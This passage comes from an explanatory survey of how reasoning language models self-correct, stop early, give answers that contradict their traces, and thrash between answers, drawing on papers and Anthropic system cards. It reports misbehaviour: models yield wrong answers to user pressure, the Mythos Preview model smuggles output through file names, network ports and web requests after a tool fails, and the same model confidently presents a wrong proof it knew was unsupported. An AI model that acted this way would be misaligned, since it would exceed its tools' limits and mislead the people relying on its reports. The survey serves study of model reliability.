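| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 45.9% | 47.5% |
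| MMMU | Academic knowledge with images | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | Logical arguments | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Reasoning models recovered more than twice as often as non-reasoning models on three of the six benchmarks, but less than half as often on LogiQA2, where non-reasoning models took more shortcuts and the shortcuts tended to work. The term "recovery" overstates what happened in some cases, because the faults include lucky guesses, which are correct answers by definition. Faulty traces with self-correction reached a correct answer 39 percentage points more often than those without it.

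The benefit appears to shrink as models grow. In the Qwen3-VL family, responses with self-correction had an advantage of 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 5.9 at 32 billion. The evidence for newer systems is more limited. Nyandwi and colleagues report the same ranking of behaviours in seven frontier models on GPQA, but they judged only the visible responses, which may not contain the full trace.

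In one experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly confident. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. The rate at which the model recovered from faulty traces on MATH-500 also fell, from 57.1% to 46.2%. A different prompt, which asked the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, use the right subject knowledge and notice missing information, raised accuracy to 90.6% on MATH-500 and 62.0% on the MMLU-Pro questions. Each prompt changed several things at once, but the results are evidence against doubting every step.

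A figure that Lee and colleagues cite from *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) seems to count against reconsideration itself. When longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, explicit reconsideration came before the model abandoned its approach in more than 67% of cases.

The 67% figure covers only changes for the worse. Models usually reconsider before correcting a wrong answer too, so the figure means little without the matching one for changes for the better. Lee and colleagues' counts also suggest that hesitation is a weak warning sign. In 960 traces from the Nemotron model on AIME 2024, before they trained it, phrases such as "wait" and "not sure" were about equally dense in correct and incorrect traces. Repeated calculation of the same numbers was a better warning sign. Among the shortest fifth of traces, it occurred 14.6 times per 100 words in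 incorrect traces and 4.9 times in correct ones.

### What early stopping saves and what it costs

If models think past the right answer, stopping them sooner could help. According to Caldarella and colleagues, stopping at the first correct prefix would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%, but identifying that prefix requires the answer key. Without the key, the usual signal for stopping is stability. The software forces an answer after each step and stops the model once $K$ answers in a row agree.

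In the multiplication example, the forced answers after successive paragraphs would probably be 1286, 1286, 1296 and 1296, before the final answer goes back to 1286. With $K = 2$, the software stops after the second paragraph and returns 1286, just before the model changes its method and finds the error. Stopping after the two answers of 1296 would have returned the right result. Stability doesn't show which pair is correct, because a model that repeats an error also gives stable answers.

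Whether stopping pays depends on how many answers further thinking would spoil and how many it would repair. Let $a$ be the accuracy at the stopping point, $s$ the share of right answers that would later turn wrong, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that would later turn right. Continuing changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Suppose a model has 60 of 100 problems right at the stopping point, and that further thinking would spoil 10% of the right answers and fix 25% of the wrong ones. Continuing would lose 6 right answers and gain 10, for a total of 64. On an easier set with 90 of 100 problems right and the same two rates, continuing would lose 9 and gain only 2 or 3, so stopping would be better. At these rates, continuing helps only if accuracy at the stopping point is below about 71%.

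When real models think before answering, they can correct far more answers than they spoil. Not thinking at all, the extreme form of early stopping, would lose those corrections. In Zhao and colleagues' results without added text, turning thinking on corrected 10.9% of Qwen3-8B's answers and spoiled 1.1%. For Hunyuan-7B, it corrected 20.5% and spoiled 7.5%.

Stopping later reduces accuracy less. Caldarella and colleagues tested the stability rule on their image-reasoning models, which averaged 17.2 steps and 66.5% accuracy without it. With $K = 5$, the average fell to 8.9 steps and accuracy to 64.3%. With $K = 2$, they fell to 5.1 steps and 63.2%. Using $K = 2$ therefore removes 70% of the steps and lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, which may be worthwhile where computation is expensive, but it does not make the models more reliable.

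The study also reports that the rule raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4% with $K = 5$. This increase is doubtful, because accuracy plus the harmful overthinking rate should equal the share of questions with a right answer at some point in the trace. That sum is 76.6% without the rule and 82.7% with it, but cutting traces short cannot add right answers to them. The two rates must come from different traces or different ways of counting.

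Training can target the harmful part of a trace more precisely than a stopping rule can. The method of Lee and colleagues gives less credit for repeated confirmations. It also penalises any stretch of a trace that leads from one intermediate answer to a wrong one, even if an earlier stretch earned a reward for reaching the right answer. The model trained with this method announced a new approach 1.07 times per trace, compared with 1.80 under the same reinforcement learning without it, while average length hardly changed. It also pointed out contradictions in its own work slightly more often than before. By contrast, the brevity bonus that had lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 left the model less able to correct wrong intermediate answers.

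## Final answers that contradict the reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer in its trace but then give a wrong final answer, as in the multiplication example, or give a right final answer after a wrong trace. Both count as think-answer mismatches.

| Trace | Final answer | Mismatch? | Multiplication example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 1296, then 1296 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 1296, then 1286 |
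| Wrong | Right | Yes | 1286, then 1296 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only if the two results differ | 1286, then 1286 (no); 1286, then 1276 (yes) |

A study that only marks traces and answers as right or wrong will miss cases where the trace reaches one wrong answer and the model gives a different wrong answer, as in the Red Hot Peppers example.

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the term "think-answer mismatch" more loosely in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, applying it mainly to flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer. A trace can contain a bad step and still end on the right result, for instance when two errors cancel out. The final answer then agrees with the trace, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

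### How researchers detect a mismatch

Detection usually takes three steps.

1. Software splits the output where the trace ends. An extractor, usually another language model, reads the trace and names the answer it concludes.
2. The software or a second model extracts the final answer.
3. The software compares the two.

The extractor should see neither the question nor the correct answer, because it might otherwise solve the problem itself. It also needs to be able to report no clear conclusion, because some traces never commit to one answer, as can happen in answer thrashing.

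Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEOP2R*, checked how accurate extraction is. They sampled 400 responses to multiple-choice questions and asked people to pick out the answer each trace had reached. The annotators agreed on 95% of the responses and disagreed mostly where the reasoning was unclear and the model seemed to guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extractor, was right 96.5% of the time.

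An error rate of about 4% is a problem when real mismatches are rarer than that. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 10 of which contradict their traces, and the extractor misreads 4% of the traces. Among the 990 consistent responses, about 40 will look like mismatches because the misread conclusion no longer fits the answer. The study would report about 50 mismatches, or 5%, and four out of five would be false alarms. If $m$ is the true mismatch rate and $e$ is the extractor's error rate, the measured rate is approximately

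$$m + (1-m)\,e$$

Errors in extracting or judging answers could distort several published mismatch rates. Jiang and colleagues report rates below 5% for video models after supervised fine-tuning, and extraction errors alone could account for nearly all of those mismatches. The rates Yao and colleagues found are also low enough that a few misjudgements could change them noticeably.

Mismatches seem to be very rare in ordinary mathematics. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-4B and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a correct reasoning trace preceded a wrong answer in at most 0.7% of responses, and a wrong trace preceded a correct answer in at most 1.9%. On MATH-500, neither kind of mismatch exceeded 0.4%, or two of the 500 problems.

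These are percentages of all responses, whereas Yao and colleagues used only wrong answers as the denominator. For the 32B distilled model on GSM8K, correct traces with wrong answers made up 0.5% of all responses but about 9% of the wrong ones.

### Right traces with wrong answers

Mismatches are much more common when a user keeps disputing a right answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, using conversations of nine rounds. The model answered a question in the first round, and in each of the next eight, the user challenged the answer without offering new evidence and repeated the question.

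The researchers used 700 questions each from MT-Consistency (general knowledge with four options), MMLU-Pro (academic questions, most with ten options) and GSM8K. They ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS-20B with its usual separate reasoning trace. They also tested Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model from 2026, with thinking off so that it reasoned in the visible response.

Qwen3-32B also served as the extractor. Li and colleagues selected questions that a model had first answered correctly, found the first round in which it answered incorrectly, and checked whether the trace in that round still ended on the correct answer.

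| Model | MT-Consistency: first wrong answers | Trace still right | MMLU-Pro: first wrong answers | Trace still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 67 | 50.7% | 40 | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 179 | 12.8% | 82 | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14 | 85.7% | 17 | 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, built-in thinking off | 21 | 19.0% | 9 | 22.2% |

In one case, Qwen3-32B was asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found and correctly chose option C, a location between two folds of the throat. After the user expressed doubt, the model went through the options again and concluded in its trace that the answer was C. But its final answer was D, which named all three locations.

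Li and colleagues conclude that a separate reasoning channel causes the mismatch between trace and answer, but the effect looks smaller in counts than in percentages. Qwen3-32B had a correct trace and a wrong answer at this point on about 34 MT-Consistency questions with thinking on, compared with 23 with thinking off. On MMLU-Pro, the counts were 20 with thinking on and 12 with it off.

Thinking had a larger effect on the other failures, in which the trace also moved away from the right answer or reached no clear conclusion. On MT-Consistency, these fell from about 156 to 33, which is the main reason mismatches rose to half of all failures.

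The mismatches don't depend on answer letters. Without multiple-choice options, 55.1% of Qwen3-32B's first wrong answers on MT-Consistency still followed a correct trace. The rate on GSM8K was lower, at 32%, but there were only 25 wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest that arithmetic leaves less room for a mismatch because the answer is the last number in the calculation.

The exact rates also depend on the procedure. In earlier runs with a fixed order of challenges and a different extractor, the rate for Qwen3-32B with thinking on was 69%. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma are based on very few wrong answers. As with loops, comparable rates for the leading closed models of 2026 do not seem to be public.

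To check the extractor, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 traces that had ended on the right answer but were followed by a wrong final answer. GPT-4o extracted the same conclusion as the extractor from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and extracted a different one from 1. It found a clear conclusion in all 100 traces from responses where both the trace and the final answer were right, so the traces in mismatches tend to be less decisive. Counting only the confirmed cases would lower the 50.7% to about 44%.

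Truncation remains a source of error, because both models read the same traces, shortened to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed the end of a long trace, both could have agreed on an intermediate conclusion that the reasoning model later changed.

Li and colleagues also measured the probability Qwen3-32B gave to each answer letter after the trace, at the point where it would write its answer. In 80 cases where the trace was right but the answer was wrong, the right letter was the most probable in 83.8%, with an average probability of 0.82. In 197 cases where the trace was wrong but the answer was right, the right letter was the most probable in only 1.5%. In both kinds of mismatch, the probabilities agreed with the trace more than with the answer the model had given.

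The researchers infer that something overrides the right letter after this point, and they suspect that the model attends late to the user's suggestion. But the software draws each token directly from the model's probabilities, with no step in between where an override could happen. The wrong letter must come either from an unlikely draw or from text that the model wrote before the letter and that the measurement left out.

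Random sampling could explain some cases. Even when the trace and the answer were both right, the right letter had an average probability of 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the others. Over thousands of answers, sampling would produce some wrong letters by chance. The researchers selected their 80 cases because the answer was wrong, so those cases may include some of these errors. Repeating the conversations with greedy decoding would show how much of the effect remains without random sampling.

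### Correcting the answer to match the trace

If the trace is right and the final answer is wrong, an obvious repair is to make the model answer again in line with its trace. Li and colleagues tried this whenever the conclusion extracted from the trace differed from the final answer.

| Question set | Answers corrected | Answers harmed | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points |
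| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points |

The middle columns give shares of the cases where the repair took place. On GSM8K, where mismatches were rare, the repair barely changed accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, the repair did harm because a trace written under pressure often discusses the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer, and the model may adopt that suggestion when it answers again.

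A second reason is probably that the repair followed wrong traces whose answers were right, which made the results worse. This must have happened often, because a repair can only harm an answer that would otherwise have been right. The check with GPT-4o did not include such cases, so it does not show how reliable the extractor was on them.

A disagreement between trace and answer therefore shows that something went wrong, but not which of the two to trust. Software could ask the model to solve the problem again without the disputed conversation. Li and colleagues did not test this. They suggest intervening while the model writes its answer, but offer no working method.

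### Wrong traces with right answers

Phan and colleagues produced the opposite kind of mismatch by planting errors. They used GPT-5 to write the opening of a trace with one wrong calculation, then let the model continue.

In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The planted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The 32B distilled DeepSeek model continued from there and concluded that she sells 10 eggs for 20 dollars. But in its final answer, the model added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the correct result of 9 eggs and 18 dollars, although the trace never mentioned a mistake.

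On GSM8K problems with planted errors, the distilled models corrected the error only in the final answer in 55% to 77% of responses, and they rarely corrected it in the trace. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.7% of the errors in the trace and another 20.1% only in the final answer.

The simplest explanation is that the models ignored the trace and either solved the problem again or remembered the answer from training. Phan and colleagues tested this in three ways. They hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, made the answer begin with a phrase referring to the thinking above, and created new problems with different names and numbers. The table shows how often a right answer followed a wrong trace.

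| Model | Original test | Question hidden | Answer refers to the trace | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 71.6% |

The results for new problems make memorisation an unlikely explanation. Hiding the question lowered the rates but left most of the effect, so the models did not need to reread it. However, the trace still contained the facts of the problem, including the 16 eggs and the numbers 3 and 4, so a model could redo the calculation without first detecting an error.

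In the duck example, the model seems to recalculate the result, because its final answer repeats the whole calculation. In another variant, the researchers ended the trace directly after the wrong sum, and the 32B model still reached the right answer in 80.1% of cases. The controls therefore rule out that the model starts over from the question, but it could still be redoing the calculation from the trace.

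Phan and colleagues also looked for an internal signal of error detection. They took the model's average internal state during final answers where it had recovered from a planted error and subtracted the average during ordinary correct answers. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's internal state as it worked raised its accuracy on GSM8K with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%.

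This is better evidence for an error signal than the recovered answers alone, because the same change also improved detection of mistakes in other texts. How much the change helps on ordinary problems is less clear, because the reported gains are mostly small and the paper gives two very different starting accuracies for Qwen3-4B on unaltered GSM8K, 57.7% and 96.0%.

Recovery was rare when the errors were not planted. The 8B model gave a right answer after only about 11% of its own wrong traces on GSM8K. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to correct because the model would hardly ever make it. The same network writes both the trace and the final answer, so it is more likely to repeat an error of its own.

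A mismatch is visible in the text, but an unfaithful trace can agree with an answer that it did not produce. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when their traces stated it. The two measures agreed on only 61.9% of steps, and 58% of the discrepancies came from steps written after the internal answer had stabilised. Replacing the text of these steps hardly changed accuracy, so much of it was probably not needed for the answer.

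### Why rewarding the answer is not enough

RL with verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer, so a right answer gets the full reward and a wrong one gets nothing, whether or not the reasoning trace is correct.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows what this does to the trace. The model writes several responses to the same problem. Each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $\bar r$ as the average reward in the group, the software calculates an advantage for each response:

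$$a_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the same advantage applies to the trace and the answer. Suppose a model tries 48 × 27 eight times and gets four right answers. The right responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If a trace correctly ends on 1296 but the final answer is 1286, the response gets −1, so training discourages the correct calculation as well as the wrong answer.

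Now suppose only one of the eight answers is right. Its advantage is +2.65, while the others get −0.38 each. If the right answer followed a faulty trace, training strongly reinforces that trace.

Over many problems, RL should still favour models whose answers follow their correct traces, because those responses earn more reward. But it does not directly penalise wrong traces that precede correct answers. Jiang and colleagues found mismatch rates of at least 16% in two video models after RL with a single reward, up from below 5% after SFT. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) also reports that ordinary GRPO improves accuracy but makes traces and answers less consistent with each other.

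Shen and colleagues try to limit the damage in text models by assuming that a fixed share of rewards is misleading and giving less weight to groups with very few right or very few wrong answers. If the assumed share is 15%, a group with only one right answer out of eight has no influence on training.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.0% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.5% with a similar algorithm called Dr. GRPO. Two smaller models gained 2.2 and 2.4 points. However, the method also discards genuine successes on hard problems. It does not use the contents of the trace, and the improvement in accuracy does not show that mismatches became rarer.

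### Rewarding consistency

Jiang and colleagues give separate rewards to different parts of the output. Their video model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describes the video, reasons about it and then answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the description contains enough information to support the correct answer, and the reward from that judgment affects only the description. The reward for a correct answer affects only the reasoning and the answer.

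The resulting model had fewer mismatches than the two video models with a single reward. It averaged 58.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for a version trained with ordinary GRPO. Training took 18 hours instead of 16.5.

The reward does not compare the trace's conclusion with the answer, so its effect on mismatches must be indirect. A good description may make the right conclusion easier to reach and leave the model less reason to give a different answer. The two models with high mismatch rates also came from other developers, so the split reward may explain only part of the difference.

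Other methods check directly whether the answer matches the reasoning. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) describes one for training models that reason about audio. A separate language model reads each trace and answer and withholds a reward if they disagree or the trace is incomplete. The check doesn't cover whether the answer is correct, so a wrong trace with the same wrong answer would pass. This reward therefore only makes sense together with one for accuracy.

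*CORA* (2026) trains a small model for this check because calling a large one for every response is slow and expensive. Replacing the small model with GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy in a comparison on visual questions. The paper suggests that a large judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of only comparing the trace with the answer. An extractor can make the same mistake, and in training its errors become part of the reward.

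The 2025 method for consistent answers shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, instead of using a judge, and has the model answer again from its original trace. If the trace concluded that the car was red, the model should choose "red" even if that option has moved from B to D. The reward is highest when both answers are right. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on video questions and 1.5 points higher on mathematics with images than with ordinary GRPO. The method only works for multiple-choice questions because it needs options to shuffle.

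*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) trains a model to locate something and mark it with a box, and measures how probable the correct answer becomes after the reasoning trace. If the trace strongly supports the correct location and the model's box fits, the response gets a large bonus. If the trace supports the correct location but the box misses, the response gets a larger penalty than one with a poor trace. A separate reward for the trace offsets some of that penalty, so that training does not simply discourage good reasoning.

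In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested two additional rewards for text models. One measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace, by cutting the trace at several points and checking how the probability of the final answer changes. The other measures whether the trace is complete enough for a second model to work out an answer without the question.

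When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with a reward only for correct answers, its answers came to depend less on the reasoning trace in 19 of 40 tasks, and the trace became less complete in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model had apparently learned those tasks without needing its trace, and the reward did not favor useful traces.

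Adding either reward generally improved both measures while accuracy stayed about the same. But neither reward requires the trace and the answer to match. If a trace clearly led to 1296 and the model answered 1286, a second model could still get 1296 from the trace, and the response would receive the full reward for completeness. It would lose only the ordinary reward for a right answer.

A model could also game the completeness reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing restatements of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

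The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning before RL on eight tasks where the traces had become nearly useless. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the example traces, and the researchers left out the final answers. With 64 examples, about 65% of traces were complete enough for the second model by the end of training, compared with less than 10% without examples. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The additional rewards do not require examples, but they did not reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

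## Recognising a wrong answer and writing it anyway

In answer thrashing, a model writes that an answer is wrong and then gives that answer anyway, often several times. This differs from an ordinary mismatch, in which the model gives no sign that its answer contradicts its trace. The term "answer thrashing" comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic found thrashing while reviewing text the model had written during training.

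### The triangle with two areas

In the published example, the model has to find the area $S$ of a triangle. It reaches the equation $-\frac{1}{2}S = -12$, which gives $S = 24$, but it writes 48, followed by a tick and a comment that this is interesting. It then multiplies correctly and gets 24, but still gives 48 cm² as its final answer.

The model goes on to write "I keep writing 48 by accident", gives 48 again, and corrects itself in capital letters. It suggests that a demon has possessed it, then says it will type 48 in its response because its fingers are possessed. The response derives $S = 24$ on one line and gives the area as 48 cm² in a box on the next. An attentive user could spot the contradiction, but software that reads only the boxed answer would record 48.

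Most of the monitoring in this trace is accurate. The model identifies the right answer, notices each time that it has written the wrong one, and correctly predicts that it will do so again. The tick after the first 48 is an exception. The model's remarks about demons and fingers don't explain anything, and probably imitate the way people write about their own slips. A model can therefore detect an error without access to what caused it.

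Control fails almost completely. The model neither wrote 24 nor warned the user that the number in the box was wrong.

### A label that rewarded 48

During reinforcement learning, an automatic check compares each answer with a stored answer, called a label. According to Anthropic, the label for this problem was wrong, so the model had received more reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels. It proposes that the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its correct calculation.

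GRPO, the algorithm described in the previous section, shows how such a conflict could arise, though Anthropic may have used a different algorithm. Suppose the model tries the problem eight times, answering 24 seven times and 48 once by mistake. Because the label wrongly gives 48 as the correct answer, only the mistaken attempt counts as a success, so training strongly reinforces it.

If the model calculated 24 and then gave the wrong answer by mistake, training strengthens both steps, so the model can learn to calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer. The published transcript would have earned the full reward if the wrong label was still in use.

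This would also explain why the result looks like a struggle. Suppose that when the model reaches the number, the memorised answer gives 48 a somewhat higher score than the calculation gives 24. The model then usually writes 48 but sometimes writes 24. Once it has written 48, it has to continue from a number that doesn't fit the calculation, and a remark about the mistake is a likely continuation. The memorised answer affects that remark much less than it affects the choice of number. This example illustrates the proposed cause, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured these scores.

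Anthropic supports its explanation with two ways of examining the network. The first is an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with a recognisable idea. Tracing the answer 48 backwards led to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had not calculated anything yet, so the number could not have come from an arithmetic slip.

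The second method uses an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal states in words. The oracle was applied to a token in the problem statement and described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. This agrees with the attribution graph but is weaker evidence, because an oracle can produce a plausible description that is wrong.

The two results are good evidence that the problem statement triggered the number. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model writes 24, but Anthropic does not report doing this for this transcript. The results don't show how the model learned the link. A wrong answer to a well-known problem could also have been in the web text used to train the model before reinforcement learning.

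### Memorised sequences in general

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, reported thrashing in situations unrelated to wrong labels. In code, for example, the model tries to write one variable name, writes another, recognises the mistake and makes it again. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind, including memorised answers, can cause thrashing.

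Suppose a program calls a variable "uid", but thousands of similar programs use "user_id" in the same line. Because that sequence is familiar, the model could keep writing "user_id" even after noting that the name is wrong here, and even if it was never rewarded for a wrong answer.

If the broader explanation is right, correcting labels would remove only some of the cases. It has less evidence behind it, because Anthropic infers it from the variety of situations and does not support it with an attribution graph like the one it used for the triangle. The broader explanation also makes it less likely that the model was deliberately giving the answer that scored, since a wrong variable name would normally earn nothing.

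Anthropic estimates that thrashing is rare, occurring in about 0.01% of training transcripts. It also estimates that thrashing was about 70% less common in the training of Mythos Preview than in that of Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The 0.01% figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Anthropic does not explain how it identified the cases.

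The triangle is also an unusually bad outcome. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview usually recovers and gives the correct output or completes its task. Occasionally it gives up and returns an empty result, such as an empty list. Anthropic gives no percentage for either outcome. An empty result is still a failure, but it is arguably a better use of control than a confident wrong answer because it does not mislead anyone.

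Anthropic did not see this behaviour in ordinary pilot tests of Opus 4.6, and it does not expect thrashing to occur at an appreciable rate outside training for either model. This is plausible for memorised answers, since few users will ask the exact problem that had a wrong label. It is less obvious for memorised code, because common code patterns also appear in users' programs.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this because Anthropic chose the transcripts, published only excerpts, and has not released the training problems or their labels. The behaviour is also too rare to find by chance. Even at the rate in training, a researcher would need about 10,000 responses to expect one case. But researchers could test the explanation on an open model by training one copy on problems with deliberately wrong labels and another on the same problems with correct labels, then counting how often each derives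 one answer and writes another.

The closest behaviour to thrashing that outside researchers have measured is in an experiment by Li, Krishnan and Padman, where Qwen3-32B gave wrong answers after correct reasoning traces when a user kept disagreeing with it. The pressure there came from the conversation, whereas in thrashing it seems to come from what the model has memorised, and the model's output mentions the error.

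### 847 attempts and 56 versions of a proof

Mythos Preview also persisted with approaches after it had recognised that they were failing. The problem in these cases was its failure to stop, which is different from thrashing, where a model tries to write one thing and produces another.

In one case, the model had to answer a simple question using a tool that runs commands on a computer. The tool returned no output, and Anthropic counted 847 attempts. After about a dozen commands had failed, the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds, such as writing the output into file names, opening network ports and hiding data in requests for web addresses. It commented in its code that this was getting desperate. Towards the end, it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

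The model did change its method here, which is a form of control, and a few of the workarounds were reasonable. But it did not stop at a sensible point and tell the user that the tool was broken. A detector that looks for repeated text could easily miss such a case because the commands kept changing. A limit on consecutive empty results would have caught it early.

The other case began with a request to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. The model quickly recognised that the problem left out necessary information but attempted a proof anyway. It wrote several times that it was stuck, and claimed to give up but carried on. It then settled on a trivial case, setting the free variables to zero. Anthropic reports that it went through this approach 56 times before confidently presenting a wrong proof.

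The model had identified the real obstacle within its first steps and should have said so. By the time it answered, that judgement no longer visibly affected its confidence. Anthropic describes these two cases as examples and does not give a rate for either kind of persistence.

### Internal activity linked to emotion

Anthropic examined these transcripts as part of its work on model welfare, the question of whether a model has interests that matter morally, because of their tone. In Opus 4.6, it found a feature linked to panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing. The feature was also active in many other long traces that showed no distress, and in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes. That is roughly 15 times the estimated rate of thrashing, so the feature cannot be used to detect it.

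Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Activity linked to words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Activity linked to "calm" and "content" did the reverse.

The timing is the most useful part for studying self-monitoring. If the activity rises as soon as the wrong word appears, something in the network may be responding to the error before the model writes a remark about it. But the trace soon fills with angry text, and processing or preparing to write that text would probably produce the same activity. An average over 40 examples cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither settles whether the model feels anything.

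Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude. In interviews, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as something that might be a genuinely bad experience, because the model calculates one thing and something compels it to write another. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce such an argument without having the experience, and because Anthropic had given some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card or its published principles for the model, or both.

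The measurements have a practical use either way. Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped it find and fix badly framed training tasks. If a model repeatedly derives 24 in its reasoning but answers 48, that is a good reason to check the label.

### Newer Claude models

In its more recent system cards, Anthropic tracks wider categories of behaviour during training. One category, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, is transcripts in which the model commits to an answer and then changes its mind at least ten times. The table combines these figures with the rates of thrashing.

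| Model | Behaviour | How common in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | About 0.03%, calculated from the figures for Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | About 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ten or more changes of answer | Above 10% at an early stage |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ten or more changes of answer | Never above 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | High expressed distress | 0.4% at its peak |
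| Claude Opus 5 | High expressed distress | 0.2% at its peak |

The higher percentages do not mean that thrashing has become more common. Thrashing requires the model to have already recognised one of its answers as wrong, and a model can change its answer ten times simply because it does not know which one is right. The newer figures also come from automated judgements of sampled transcripts, and they vary during training.

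Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and Anthropic reports that the model switched between them 30 times before committing to one. At one point it put the odds at about 50-50. If the problem was ambiguous, that estimate was accurate, and further reasoning could not have settled the question. The model could have stopped after the first few switches, chosen one reading and told the user about the other.

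The stopping rule that Caldarella and colleagues tested requires several consecutive intermediate answers to agree, so it would not have stopped this trace while the answers alternated. A rule that counts changes of answer would work better here, but it would still need a way to choose which answer to return. In a case like the triangle, the most frequent answer could be the memorised one.

The rates seem to be falling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports that frustration, prolonged uncertainty and outbursts were less common in training than for Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its efforts to reduce such behaviour have at least partly worked, but does not describe those efforts alongside the figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model expressed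 distress slightly less often in this stage of training than other recent models.

Training could teach a model to stop writing about its frustration while it continues to give answers it has recognised as wrong, so less distress in the text does not necessarily mean better control. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report how often the final answer contradicts a result the model has repeatedly confirmed, whatever the tone of the trace.

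## How a model's confidence is measured

In answer thrashing, the model writes that its answer is wrong. Most wrong answers come without such a remark, so users and researchers need another way to judge how much to trust an answer. They use confidence, the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The four common ways to measure it can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Four sources of a confidence value

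The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models pick one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). This works with any model, including closed ones, and takes little extra compute. But the model generates the number like any other text, and RL with verifiable rewards does not reward the model for making it accurate. Stated confidence may also express something other than the chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models stated their confidence in an answer and later decided whether to give it to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

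A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can instead multiply them across the answer. If the answer $y$ has $L$ tokens and $x$ is the question, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

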